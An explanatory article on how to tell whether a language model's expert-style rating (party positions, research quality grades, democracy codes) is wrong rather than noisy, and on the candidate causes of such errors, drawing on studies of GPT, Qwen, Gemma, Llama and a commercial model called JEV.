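# Finding out why a language model gave a wrong expert-style rating

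## What an expert-style rating is, and what its user cannot see

An expert-style rating is a judgement, here mostly a number on a fixed scale, that a large language model gives in place of a specialist. For decades, political scientists have asked country specialists to place parties between left and right, or to grade how far a government respects academic freedom. Governments pay panels of professors to grade research. These exercises are slow and expensive, and they leave gaps, since no survey covers every party in every year. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, will produce a number for any party, country or article in about a second. Researchers check these numbers against a reference rating, which is either one expert's rating or an average of several experts' ratings.

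Sometimes the two disagree, and someone has to say why the model's number is wrong. That person usually has the number and perhaps a paragraph of explanation that the model wrote with it. They normally can't see the model's training text or the calculation that produced the number.

### Two cases: parties and journal articles

In *Mapping (A)Ideology*, Di Leo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to place European parties on a left-right scale. For each European Parliament election from 1979 to 2019, they gave GPT-3.5 the names and countries of every possible pair of parties and asked which party in each pair was more right-wing. They asked each question seven times and kept the most common answer. They then used a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for turning pairwise contests into a ranking, to give each party *i* a position θᵢ, chosen so that the probability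 of party *i* being judged to the right of party *j* is exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)). Each party's position therefore combines a hundred or more separate answers, and an error in it need not come from any single wrong answer.

As reference ratings they used, among others, the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place the parties of the countries they study. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026), in *JEV versus LLMs*, repeated the exercise on 347,801 pairs with newer models, asking each question once. Averaged over the eight election years with expert placements, the correlation with the experts was 0.877 for JEV, a commercial model of September 2026, and 0.844 for GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model. Qwen3.8-27B, whose weights anyone can download, reached 0.755. The GPT-3.5 scale of the original study stood at 0.772. The gap between JEV and GPT-6 Luna could be chance in every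 one of the eight years, whereas Qwen3.8-27B trailed JEV in all of them. (Some of the agreement may come from memory of the published expert placements themselves.)

The ratings are useful: squaring the correlation of 0.877 gives 0.77, so roughly three quarters of the variation in the expert placements goes along with variation in JEV's scale. But a correlation describes the whole set of parties, so a scale can reach 0.88 and still put a particular party on the wrong side of the centre. The experts also placed only 74 to 239 parties a year, in samples of 112 to 362, and none for 1979. The model's ratings are most useful where the survey has no placements, but nobody can check them against the survey there. Denney and DiGiuseppe also asked for 53 democracy indicators in 171 countries, giving only the country's name and the year. JEV's code matched that of V-Dem, a project that collects expert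 codings of political systems, in 54% of cases and was within one level in 92%.

The second case concerns journal articles. The UK grades its universities' research through the Research Excellence Framework (REF). For the 2021 round, 1,120 experts, most of them senior professors, read the submitted work and graded each item for rigour, originality and significance, from 1* (nationally recognised) to 4* (world leading) (Thelwall and Mohammadi, 2025, *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*). The grades influence how a block grant is distributed, which *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) puts at about £14 billion over the life of the exercise. Mike Thelwall, an information scientist at Sheffield, and his co-authors have given language models nearly the same instructions the human assessors received, followed by the title and abstract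 of one article, and asked for a score.

The reference grades of individual articles no longer exist, and the public record holds only the spread of grades for each department, so researchers assign every article its department's average. If a department earned 4* for 90% of its articles and 3* for the rest, each article counts as 3.9. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (Thelwall, 2024) compared ChatGPT 4o-mini's scores with these averages and found rank correlations from 0.08 in philosophy to 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, except in clinical medicine, where the correlation was −0.12. That negative result may be due to chance, because the study had at most 200 articles per field and later work, summarised in *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025), found positive correlations in all fields, the strongest in the health and physical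 sciences.

*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from three models with real ratings of 58 articles from one department's internal review, and the scores were again moderately correlated with the ratings. The scores also bunched together. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, returned a 3 for 1,657 of 1,740 requests when it received the articles as PDF files. Researchers in the field therefore mostly disregard the literal score and look at how the scores rank a set of articles. That ranking can help someone sort a large number of articles, but it is much weaker support for a claim about one article.

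The party case is a recall task, because the model receives only a party's name, a country and a year, and must answer from what it learned in training. The journal case is a reading task, because the prompt contains the text to be judged. In a reading task, an investigator can remove a sentence from the abstract and ask again to see whether the rating changes. This is less useful in a recall task, because the prompt contains little to remove and the information behind the rating is stored in the model.

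The distinction concerns what is in the prompt, so information from outside the supplied text may still affect the rating in a reading task. The training data may include, for example, both a 2016 article and later praise for it, although *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) cites tests in which ChatGPT rarely identified an article's journal or department from its title and abstract. Models also don't read in the sense that an assessor does. Langfeldt and colleagues call the scores guesses rather than evaluations because the models do about as well with the abstract as with the full article.

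### How a model produces a score

Mechanically, a language model is a very large formula. It takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The adjustable numbers in the formula are called its weights.

In pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. Most of what a model can later reproduce about a small party enters the weights at this stage, as a by-product of predicting text about the party, and the weights contain no record of which document contributed what. In post-training, the developer adjusts the weights further, using examples of instructions with suitable replies and rewards for replies that people or automatic checks prefer. Post-training makes the model answer a request for a rating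 with a rating instead of, for example, more questions in the same style. It can also change which rating the model gives.

During ordinary use the weights stay fixed. The prompt goes in and probabilities for the next token come out. Suppose a user asks for a score from 1 to 5 and nothing else, and the model assigns these probabilities:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

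The most probable score is 3. The expected score, the average weighted by probability, is 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.50 + 4 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.05 = 3.2.

The rating the user receives depends on sampling, the step in which the software picks one token. If it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, it picks a 3 in 50% of requests, a 4 in 30% and a 1 in 5%. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities less or more even. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one, which raises the probability of a 3 from 0.50 to about 0.70. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the 3.

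If the expert's rating was 4, the model's most probable score is off by 1, its expected score is off by 0.8, and a randomly drawn score is exactly right 30% of the time. Someone who sees only a "3" also cannot tell this article from one where the probabilities of 2 and 4 are swapped, giving an expected score of 2.8.

Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, extracted such probabilities from ChatGPT 4o-mini for 96,800 REF articles. They asked for only a score, capped the reply at five tokens, and located the token with the score. From the alternatives for that token, they kept the probabilities of valid scores and rescaled them to sum to one. In one example, the model wrote 3* on all five attempts, but the probability of 4* ranged from 8% to 18% and the expected score from 3.08 to 3.18. Across all the articles, expected scores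 agreed with the REF results somewhat better than written scores did, so the probabilities contain information missing from the written score, at least for ranking.

A rationale, the text that a model writes to explain or prepare its rating, complicates this. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. If the prompt lets the model discuss the article before scoring it, the score probabilities depend on that discussion as well as on the abstract, and another attempt would produce a different discussion. Langfeldt and colleagues mention an 800-word ChatGPT review of a 180-word abstract, but even a rationale that long may not name the factors that determined the score.

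### Levels of access

How far an investigator can get depends on what the model's owner lets out. The levels of access, from least to most revealing, are roughly these:

| Level of access | What the investigator can examine |
|---|---|
| Rating alone | The number, and how it changes when the prompt changes |
| Written rationale | The number and the text around it |
| Token probabilities | How close the other scores came |
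| Weights | Every step of the calculation |
| Weights and training data | The calculation and the text that shaped it |

Some commercial interfaces report only a few token probabilities, or none. According to Denney and DiGiuseppe, OpenAI returns at most the five most probable tokens at each position for GPT-6 Luna, and returns none if the model reasons before it answers. On a nine-point scale, at least four levels therefore have no reported probability. Anthropic reports no token probabilities for its models, and Google reported none for Gemini when Thelwall and Yang wrote in 2025.

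Open weights remove most of these limits, but only if the researcher has enough access to the running model. Denney and DiGiuseppe ran Qwen3.8-27B through a hosting company and asked for the twenty most probable tokens at each position. A researcher who runs the same model on their own machine can compute the probability of every token, with or without reasoning, and can also inspect or alter the calculation between prompt and answer. Most developers who publish weights still do not publish the training text.

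Someone who gets a wrong rating from a closed model might therefore study an open model that does the same task. Thelwall and Mohammadi found that medium-sized open models ranked health and life science articles about as well as ChatGPT 4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash did, and that models trained to reason had no clear advantage. But models with similar overall accuracy don't necessarily make the same errors on the same articles, and an explanation of the open model's mistake is only a hypothesis about the closed model.

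### JEV: probabilities without text or a published design

JEV can produce good ratings, but its user sees very little about how it reached them. Its vendor, TypeSafe, markets it as a "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. A user sends a text and one or more questions with fixed answer options, and gets back an answer to each question and a probability for every option. These probabilities are more complete than those from the OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces. However, JEV gives no written explanation, so the user has no rationale to examine.

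TypeSafe says it built JEV with a new architecture, sampler and training algorithm, but gives no technical description of any of them. It calls the training method "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" and says the aim is to produce probabilities that match how often the answers are right. It has not published the training data or the reward used in training. Its chief executive told the news site TechCrunch that the data are entirely synthetic, which leaves open what produced them.

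Denney and DiGiuseppe inferred some of how the service works from 495,943 responses. Every probability was a multiple of 0.01 and about one in seven was exactly zero, so the service apparently rounds, and a reported zero can mean any value below 0.005. For questions with a scale, the returned score is the expected level, calculated in the same way as the 3.2 above except that JEV counts the lowest level as zero. This calculation reproduced 99.8% of the 6,432 scores they checked. Each response also includes an output token count, which depended on the form of the question and never on the answer. They consider this consistent with the vendor's statement that JEV writes no text, but note that TypeSafe does not bill for output and the count may mean nothing.

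All of these regularities are features of the interface. A wholly new kind of model could produce them, but so could an ordinary language model if its operator read off its scores for the permitted answers, ignored all other tokens, rescaled the remaining scores and rounded them. Collecting another half a million outputs would not show which kind of model JEV is. Denney and DiGiuseppe suggest two checks that would provide some evidence. If the input-token counts that JEV reports matched one known model family's way of splitting text, that would point to a base model from that family. If JEV and one particular language model disagreed with other models in the same way on the same items, more often than shared difficulty explains, that would point to JEV having learned from that model. They ran neither check, and in their view only a technical report, open weights or a named base model would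 settle what kind of model JEV is.

TypeSafe publishes no log of changes to the model, and Denney and DiGiuseppe could not tell whether the weights had changed between their data collection dates, which were days apart. An investigator who returns to a wrong rating a week later may be testing a different model.

### Three meanings of "why this number?"

In one request, Denney and DiGiuseppe named the Freiheitliche Partei Österreichs and the Sozialdemokratische Partei Österreichs, gave Austria as the country of both, and asked which was more right-wing in 1979. Suppose the finished scale puts the Freiheitliche Partei too far to the right for that year, and someone asks why.

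A user may want to know which features of the input affected the rating. The only candidates are the names, the countries and the year. Perhaps the word "Sozialdemokratische" decided this comparison, and the model would have rated any other party as further right. Perhaps the year made no difference, and the model would have given the same answer for 2019. The user can test both ideas by changing the words and asking again, which requires access only to the model's ratings.

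They may instead be asking which computation produced the rating. The model could have inferred it from the political words in the names. It could also have used information about the two parties as they were in 1979, or their reputation in recent decades. These routes can lead to the same rating and may respond the same way to many changes of wording, so testing the input narrows the possibilities but may not identify which route the model used. Examining the computation directly requires access to the model's weights.

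The question may instead be which training material, such as encyclopedia entries, news reports or tables of party positions, gave the weights whatever association they have. Even complete knowledge of the computation might show only that the model relies on a stored link between the party and the far right, not where that link came from. Nor can an investigator show that a web page made any difference to the rating just by finding the same wrong placement on it and proving that the page was in the training data.

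People who ask "why" often want to fix something, and the fix depends on which question they have answered. If the model ignores the year, rewording the prompt may help. If the training data held almost nothing about the party, rewording will not help much, but adding a description of the party to the prompt might. Other little-known parties probably need the same fix.

Research on the journal scores has so far made the most progress on the input. Kousha and Thelwall found that longer abstracts in more complex language are associated with higher ChatGPT scores in many fields. The association is stronger than with REF scores, but they did not test for cause and effect. On the computation, they write that the reason for the models' moderate agreement with human scores "is not known". On the party scale, Di Leo and colleagues call language models a black box and consider it practically impossible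 to trace the sources behind an answer. That is hard to dispute for GPT-3.5, because OpenAI has not released its weights or training data, but it is less certain for models whose developers publish both.

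## Establishing that a rating is wrong and not just noisy

An investigator has to show that a model's rating is wrong before asking why. The rating may differ from the reference rating by chance, since the model might return a different number on the next request, and another panel of experts might have agreed with its rating. Changing the prompt or searching the training data won't reveal a cause for a gap that arose by chance. Looking for a cause makes sense once the gap has persisted across repeated requests and is larger than the experts' own disagreement could easily produce.

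### What a gap consists of

Suppose a model's ratings of a party would average M over an unlimited number of identical requests, and the ratings of an unlimited panel of comparable experts would average T. One run gives a rating m, which scatters around M with variance σₘ². The reference rating r comes from only a few experts, so it scatters around T with a standard error of σᵣ. If the two kinds of scatter are independent, the expected squared error is

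E[(m − r)²] = (M − T)² + σₘ² + σᵣ²

The systematic gap, M − T, is the part worth explaining. Averaging n runs reduces the model's variance to σₘ²/n but doesn't change this gap or the error in the reference. Reducing the reference error takes more experts.

Independence fails if the training data contained the reference ratings. A model that had learned them would reproduce the panel's chance errors, so a small gap would be poor evidence that the rating is right. T is also only the average rating such experts would give, so it includes any prejudice about a party that they share.

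In an invented example, a model rates a party five times on a scale from 0 to 10 and returns 7.4, 7.0, 7.8, 7.2 and 7.6. The mean is 7.4 and the variance is 0.10, so the standard error of the mean is √(0.10/5), or about 0.14. The expert mean is 6.0 with a standard error of 0.5, roughly what six experts would produce if their ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2. The gap is 1.4, and its standard error is √(0.14² + 0.5²), or about 0.52. An approximate 95% interval for the systematic gap runs from 0.4 to 2.4. The model probably places this party further right than experts would, but the size of the error is very uncertain.

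Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the experts. A thousand more runs of the model would only reduce the combined standard error from 0.52 to 0.50. If the expert mean had a standard error of 1.0, a gap of 1.4 could easily be noise, however many times the model gave 7.4.

How the party was chosen also matters. The gap is 2.7 times its standard error, and chance alone produces one that large about 7 times in 1,000. Someone who checks 200 parties and picks out the worst should expect one or two such gaps even if the model has no systematic error. Running the model again won't reveal that these gaps are due to chance, because the chance error in the expert mean stays the same, but a second reference might. For parties, Denney and DiGiuseppe also had voters' placements and scores based on manifestos. The manifesto scores are a weak check because their correlation with JEV's scale was only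 0.45 to 0.62, depending on the year.

### Repeating the request

Commercial models vary from run to run even at temperature zero. Denney and DiGiuseppe sent some requests to GPT-6 Luna twice, both times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, and got the same answer 95.3% to 97.1% of the time. JEV, which has no temperature setting, picked the same winner in 98.6% of 493 repeated comparisons between pairs of survey answers. Di Leo and colleagues reported 93.23% agreement across seven runs with GPT-3.5. A single comparison can therefore be a fluke, but flukes at these rates should largely average out in a party's position on the finished scale.

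A model can also give the same wrong rating every time. Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four models grade 122 patient case summaries written by medical students, which two experts had already graded with the same rubric. They report the results in *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*. Each model ran five times at temperature zero. With instructions but no graded examples, Claude Sonnet 4 gave practically identical grades in all five runs, and 59% of its grades exactly matched the experts'. Mistral Large changed its grades more often, but 76% of them matched.

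Reliability figures for averages can make single ratings look steadier than they are. For GPT-4o and Mistral Large, with the same prompt, Stadler and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.92, which is the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between summaries rather than between runs. Chance-corrected exact agreement between runs was much lower, at 0.59 and 0.66 respectively. A simple explanation for the gap is that the 0.92 describes the average of five runs. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to about 0.70 for a single run, which is what most users have. Stadler and colleagues instead suggest that the models may anchor the scale differently from the experts, but both statistics compare a model only with itself.

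### Order effects

Identical requests present the options in an identical order, so repetition can't reveal an effect of order. Denney and DiGiuseppe tested for one by showing JEV pairs of survey answers about interest rates, asking which showed more knowledge, and then swapping the two. The winner changed in 8.8% of pairs, and how often it changed depended heavily on how sure JEV had been:

| Probability JEV gave its choice | Pairs | Winner changed after the swap |
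|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 37% |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 2,984 | 11% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 2,881 | 1.4% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% |
| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0% |

(JEV could also call a pair equal, which is why its preferred option sometimes had a probability below 0.50.)

The direction of the effect is hard to predict. JEV leaned slightly towards the second answer on interest rates and showed almost no lean on a second set of questions, while TypeSafe's documentation describes a lean towards the first option. GPT-6 Luna chose the first answer too often on the survey pairs, but on the party pairs it chose the second party more often than the expert placements imply.

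The party scale is vulnerable to this. Each pair of parties appears in only one order, sorted in the original files by country and then by party name. If a model tends to pick the second party as the more right-wing one, parties late in the list come out too far to the right, and seven identical runs all repeat the error. JEV chose the first party in 46.6% of pairs. This could be because it favours the second position or because the later parties really are somewhat further right, and data from a single order can't show which.

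### How far the experts agree

Experts also disagreed about some of the survey pairs. The raters were respondents who had given some of the most knowledgeable answers, and 140 pairs had more than one judgement. Two judgements of the same pair agreed 75.2% of the time. JEV matched 80.1% of the judgements, and no scorer could have matched more than 87.1%, because when three raters split two to one, any answer contradicts at least one of them.

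JEV therefore contradicted 19.9% of the judgements, but even a perfect scorer would have contradicted 12.9%. Only the remaining 7 percentage points count against the model. An investigator who has only one rater's verdict on one pair can't tell whether a perfect scorer would also have contradicted it.

It helps to have the individual ratings as well as their average, because they show whether the experts were unanimous or split. V-Dem has a dataset of individual ratings, with a median of six experts behind each code in the replication. Its published codes aren't simple averages, because they also adjust for differences in how experts use the scale. Some studies drop the disputed cases. For one set of tweets, Denney and DiGiuseppe followed the original study and scored the models only on the 2,403 of 2,559 tweets whose two annotators agreed. This makes the reference cleaner but leaves out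 many of the cases where a model's answer would be most open to dispute.

### When the reference is a proxy

The individual grades for REF articles are gone, so most studies rely on departmental averages. Thelwall and Mohammadi point out that using averages weakens every correlation but should still show which of two models is better. Averages can mislead if a model favours a department for something other than quality, such as its writing style or usual methods.

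In clinical medicine the proxy is very weak. In *Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT*, Thelwall, Jiang and Bath (2025) correlated scores from ChatGPT 4o-mini, a 2024 model, with departmental averages for 9,872 articles. The correlation was 0.134, compared with −0.12 in Thelwall's earlier and much smaller sample. The theoretical maximum was 0.226, so the model achieved about 59% of the highest possible correlation.

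Departmental averages are also weak evidence about any one article. If the maximum of 0.226 is the correlation that the true grades would have with those averages, the averages account for about 5% of the variation in grades (0.226² ≈ 0.05). When a model scores an article well below its department's average, the average therefore gives almost no help in deciding whether the model underrated the article or the article is one of the department's weaker ones. Comparing whole departments is a fairer test. Across 31 of them, the mean ChatGPT score correlated at 0.395 with the mean REF score, but with so few departments a rough 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.66.

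Thelwall has also graded 2,780 health and life science articles himself, so each has its own reference grade. He isn't a specialist in any of the six fields they come from. Because he was the only grader, we can't estimate σᵣ, so we can't tell how large a gap between his grade and the model's must be to count as an error.

### Different uses of the scale

Part of a systematic gap may come from the model's average bias rather than from the case being rated. On the democracy indicators, Llama-3.1 70B's codes were on average 0.50 of a level above V-Dem's, and GPT-4o's were 0.28 below. If a Llama code is one level too high, the model's average bias accounts for half of that, and only the other half is specific to the country. In the invented case, suppose the model places parties 0.9 too far to the right on average. That leaves a gap of 0.5 for this party, which is about one standard error and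 needs no separate explanation.

The main problem with models' ratings of journal articles is that too many of them are 3*. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) describes more than 1.6 million requests to Gemma3 27b, an open model from Google, about the 2,780 articles that Thelwall graded. Gemma3 never gave a 1*, although about 1% of the reference grades were 1*. In one typical set of scores, it gave 3* to 2,643 articles, 2* to 102 and 4* to 35. Nobody knows why models favor 3*. The paper's guesses include the wording of the grading instructions and a general tendency towards cautious optimism that models may learn from the examples in post-training.

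This is why averaging runs improves a ranking more than it improves any single score. In an example from the paper, four articles have human grades of 4*, 3*, 2* and 1*, and the model's five scores for each article have averages of 3.2, 3.0, 2.8 and 2.6. The averages put the articles in the right order, but three of the four are wrong, the last by 1.6. Averaging removes much of the scatter and brings each score close to its M. The small differences between the M values are enough to rank the articles, but averaging doesn't move M any closer to the human grade. In all 16 of Thelwall and Mohammadi's comparisons, the average of five scores ranked articles better than a single score did.

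A model's rating of 3* for an article that experts graded 4* is weak evidence that the model misjudged the article. The evidence would be stronger if the model's average score for the article fell below its averages for articles that the experts graded lower.

The answer options also affect how repeatable a score looks. Gemma3 changed its score on roughly 3% to 5% of repeats when the prompt asked for a whole number, and on 29.3% when the prompt also allowed values in between. Yet the average correlation with the reference grades rose slightly when those values were allowed, from 0.348 to 0.377. The whole-number scale had apparently been rounding away real differences, so a model that gives five identical 3s might have given 2.7 if fractions were allowed. This doesn't hold for every model, as ChatGPT 4.1-mini ranked articles worse when the prompt allowed fractions.

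Rewording a prompt reveals variation that repeating the same prompt does not. For Llama 4 Scout, 58 similar prompts gave correlations with the reference from 0.027 to 0.403, and averaging all 58 scores gave a correlation of 0.446. Each prompt ran only once, so some of that gain may come from having 58 scores instead of one. The Gemma3 comparison is fairer because it uses ten scores on each side. Mixing the wordings of the plain whole-number prompt raised Gemma3's correlation only from 0.348 to 0.373.

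### Whether the model's certainty flags its errors

If a model were less certain when it was wrong, its token probabilities would show which ratings to check. Two measures test different parts of this idea.

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 0.8. Denney and DiGiuseppe measure calibration by sorting a model's answers into ten groups by probability and comparing each group's probability with the share of its answers that match the human coders. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, weighted by group size, and zero is perfect. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong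 one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

A model can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If it gives every answer a probability of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, its calibration is perfect, but its AUROC is 0.5 because the probabilities are the same for right and wrong answers.

The results for the democracy indicators were as follows:

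| Model | Exact matches with V-Dem | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 54% | 0.057 | 0.692 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51% | 0.152 | 0.673 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 52% | 0.390 | 0.612 |

GPT-6 Luna gave its chosen level an average probability of 0.91 and was right 52% of the time. The probability was above 0.99 for about half of its codes. Rescaling the probabilities using enough checked cases could correct this overconfidence, so that 0.91 becomes something like 0.52, but it would keep them in the same order, so the AUROC would stay at 0.612. JEV's probabilities are much better calibrated, but they still rank a right code above a wrong one only 69% of the time. Someone with 9,000 codes to check could reasonably start with the least certain ones, but the probability is weak evidence about whether a single suspicious code is wrong.

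A token probability mostly indicates what the model would answer if asked again. Thelwall and Yang found that ChatGPT 4o-mini's token probabilities closely matched the spread of scores it gave the same article in other runs. Token probabilities are therefore a good guide to σₘ², but a model can be almost certain to repeat an answer that is far from the experts'.

Asking the model to state its certainty works worse. Thelwall and Yang also asked ChatGPT for the percentage chance of each score. For health and life science articles, more than half of the replies gave the same four figures: 10% for 1*, 20% for 2*, 40% for 3* and 30% for 4*. When ChatGPT was asked only to score the articles it had given those figures, over 90% of its scores were 3*.

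### Choosing runs, orders and cases

Five runs are a reasonable start for one suspicious rating, since estimating σₘ² takes several. More are useful only while σₘ²/n is large compared with σᵣ². Spreading the runs out also helps. JEV's probabilities moved by about 0.006 between duplicates in the same batch and by 0.012 between requests a median of 47 minutes apart, so five requests in quick succession may understate the variation. If the model returns the same whole number every time, further identical runs are a waste, and token probabilities or reworded prompts will be more informative.

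Each pair should be compared in both orders. For one party with a suspicious rating, this means at most 361 extra requests, which would cost less than a cent at JEV's price. If reversing the pairs changes the party's position, that part of the gap is an order effect and doesn't need to be explained by anything about the party.

The reference will often be too uncertain to support a claim about a single case, but a group can be tested instead, such as all the small regional parties in the survey. If 25 parties each have a gap with a standard error of 0.52, and their errors are independent, the standard error of their average gap is about 0.10. A systematic gap of 0.3 would then be detectable, though it would be too small to detect in any one party. This finding would be about small regional parties in general, and the party that raised the question might be an exception.

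## Possible causes of a wrong rating, and why one error fits several

Even when an investigator knows that a rating is wrong, several explanations will usually fit. Suppose the party that the model placed at 7.4 and the experts at 6.0 is a small regional one, and a second group of experts confirms the gap. The error might come from the training data, from how the model uses what it learned, or from how it turns a judgement into a number.

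### Seven candidate causes

The training data may have contained very little about the party, perhaps only its name in a few election tables. The model will usually still return a number.

Alternatively, the data may have contained false or one-sided information. If most of the text about the party came from opponents who called it extremist, the model could learn that text perfectly and still place the party too far to the right.

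The model may also have learned the relevant facts without using them. If asked about the party's programme, it might correctly answer that the party wants higher taxes and more public housing, yet give a rating that reflects neither. Researchers who have the model's weights can test for such failures of recall.

Or the model's knowledge may be out of date, because the party moved towards the centre after the developer collected the training data. The same error can occur even when the data include the move, if older descriptions greatly outnumber newer ones.

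A model may base its rating on surface features rather than substance. Portugal's Partido Social Democrata is a centre-right party, so a model that relied on the words in its name would place it too far to the left.

Post-training may have taught the model a habit, such as avoiding extreme numbers. Gemma3's tendency to rate almost every article 3* could be an example. A model that avoids extreme numbers might describe a party as radical and still give it a moderate rating.

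Finally, the model may read the scale differently from the experts. Denney and DiGiuseppe found a similar problem with categories when they asked models to sort 37,709 terrorist incidents into nine types of attack. The reference labels came from a database whose codebook reserves "assassination" for attacks on specific, prominent people, and uses that label even if the attackers used a bomb. Qwen3.8-27B recognised 28% of the assassinations when it was given only the names of the types. With the codebook's definitions in the prompt, it recognised 75%, although its success rate on bombings fell from 85% to 73%. The incident descriptions were the same both times, so many of the original errors on assassinations came from not knowing the database's definitions.

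One error can have several of these causes. For example, thin coverage of a party may lead a model to rely on the party's name because it has little other information.

### What each cause predicts

Each cause leads to expectations about which other ratings will be wrong and what would correct them. These are tendencies, with plenty of exceptions:

| Cause | Obscure cases | Recent changes | Repeated runs | Other models | Added information |
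|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin coverage | Larger errors | Larger errors where little text covers the change | Scatter, or the same default each time | Similar errors if their data have the same gap | Facts help |
| False or one-sided sources | Larger errors where a few sources dominate | No clear pattern | Same error | Same error if they learned from the same sources | Facts help if they outweigh what the model learned |
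| Failed recall | Larger errors | Larger errors if older facts come up more easily | Same error or scatter | Errors may differ | Facts help, and a hint may be enough |
| Out-of-date knowledge | No clear pattern | Larger errors, towards the old value | Same error | Newer models do better | Recent facts help |
| Surface features | Larger errors | Errors persist while the name or wording stays the same | Same error | Often the same error | Facts help if they outweigh the surface feature |
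| Post-training habit | Larger errors if obscure cases are also extreme | Ratings understate large changes | Same error | Depends on each developer's post-training | Facts help little |
| Different reading of the scale | No clear pattern | No clear pattern | Same error | Depends on how each model reads the scale | Definitions help, facts help little |

Thin coverage, failed recall and reliance on surface features would all produce larger errors for obscure cases, so finding such errors doesn't show which cause is responsible. Nearly every cause would also make the model repeat its error, so repeated runs help to establish an error but do little to explain it.

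If adding facts to the prompt, such as a summary of the party's programme, improves the rating, the problem probably lay in the facts the model had learned or retrieved. The improvement won't show whether the facts were missing, wrong, outdated or unused.

### Opposite errors on the democracy codes

In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025) found that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 70B erred in opposite directions on the same questions. They had both models code the 53 V-Dem indicators, such as how far the media are biased against the opposition, for 171 countries in 2023. Each prompt contained a short introduction and the question and answer levels from V-Dem's codebook, with no examples or background text. GPT-4o declined to answer only 5 of the 9,063 questions, and Llama only 129.

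For each country, Weidmann and colleagues calculated how well a model's 53 codes correlated with V-Dem's and how far they differed on average. The mean correlation was 0.64 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for Llama. GPT-4o rated about 80% of countries too low and Llama rated 97% too high, so a few extreme countries can't account for the average differences given earlier (−0.28 of a level for GPT-4o and +0.50 for Llama).

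The reference might be wrong. Some political scientists suspect that psychological biases have led V-Dem's experts to exaggerate the recent decline of democracy, in which case an accurate model would look too optimistic. But an error in the reference would shift both models' differences from it by the same amount in the same direction, so it can't explain the gap of 0.78 of a level between Llama and GPT-4o.

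The same reasoning counts against any cause that affects both models equally, such as both having learned the same false claim from the web. Thin coverage doesn't explain the pattern well on its own, because knowing little about a country is no reason for a model to err consistently in one direction. It could still explain where the errors occur if each model has a default rating for countries it knows little about, low for GPT-4o and high for Llama.

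The results fit that account. Both models matched V-Dem almost perfectly in countries where the experts agreed with one another. Where the experts disagreed, Llama's ratings were higher than V-Dem's and GPT-4o's were lower. If Llama's only error were applying a more generous standard than the experts at every level of the scale, its ratings should also have been too high where the experts agreed. But experts may agree most about countries at the very top or bottom of the scale, where the scale's limits prevent Llama from rating a top country too high or GPT-4o from rating a bottom one too low.

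Weidmann and colleagues call the two tendencies "attitudes", but that label doesn't explain them. The two developers could have used different training text or rewarded different kinds of answer in post-training, and either could make a model's answers consistently gloomy or cheerful.

They also looked more closely at El Salvador and Niger, where the models had done badly. They picked four indicators that should be easy to observe, such as whether the government bans parties, and four that texts rarely discuss explicitly, such as whether political power depends on socioeconomic position. If missing information were the problem, the models should have done worse on the second four. But Llama's codes for El Salvador were also far off on the easily observed indicators, and GPT-4o's codes for Niger were too low throughout. This is some evidence that missing information wasn't the problem, but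 it comes from only eight indicators in two countries chosen for their poor results.

Niger's army overthrew the president in July 2023, so a model with out-of-date knowledge would have rated the country as more democratic than the experts did. GPT-4o rated it as less democratic. Its general tendency to give pessimistic ratings could explain the error. It might also have interpreted the question differently and coded the regime after the coup, while the experts' codes for 2023 partly reflected the months before it.

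Averaging the two models' codes reduced the mean difference from V-Dem to about 0.1, the average of −0.28 and +0.50, but did little else. When Denney and DiGiuseppe rescored the published codes, the mean correlation with V-Dem was 0.64 for the averaged codes and 0.63 for GPT-4o alone. Opposite offsets cancel regardless of their cause, so the cancellation doesn't help identify it.

### Recent changes and training cut-offs

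If out-of-date knowledge were behind many of the errors, the models should do worst on codes that had recently changed. V-Dem changed 877 of the 9,041 codes between 2022 and 2023, and Denney and DiGiuseppe scored those separately. They included three newer models, whose developers trained them after V-Dem had released the 2023 codes:

| Model | Trained before or after the release | Exact matches, all codes | Exact matches, changed codes |
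|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Before | 49% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | Before | 46% | 29% |
| JEV | After | 54% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | After | 52% | 38% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | After | 51% | 35% |

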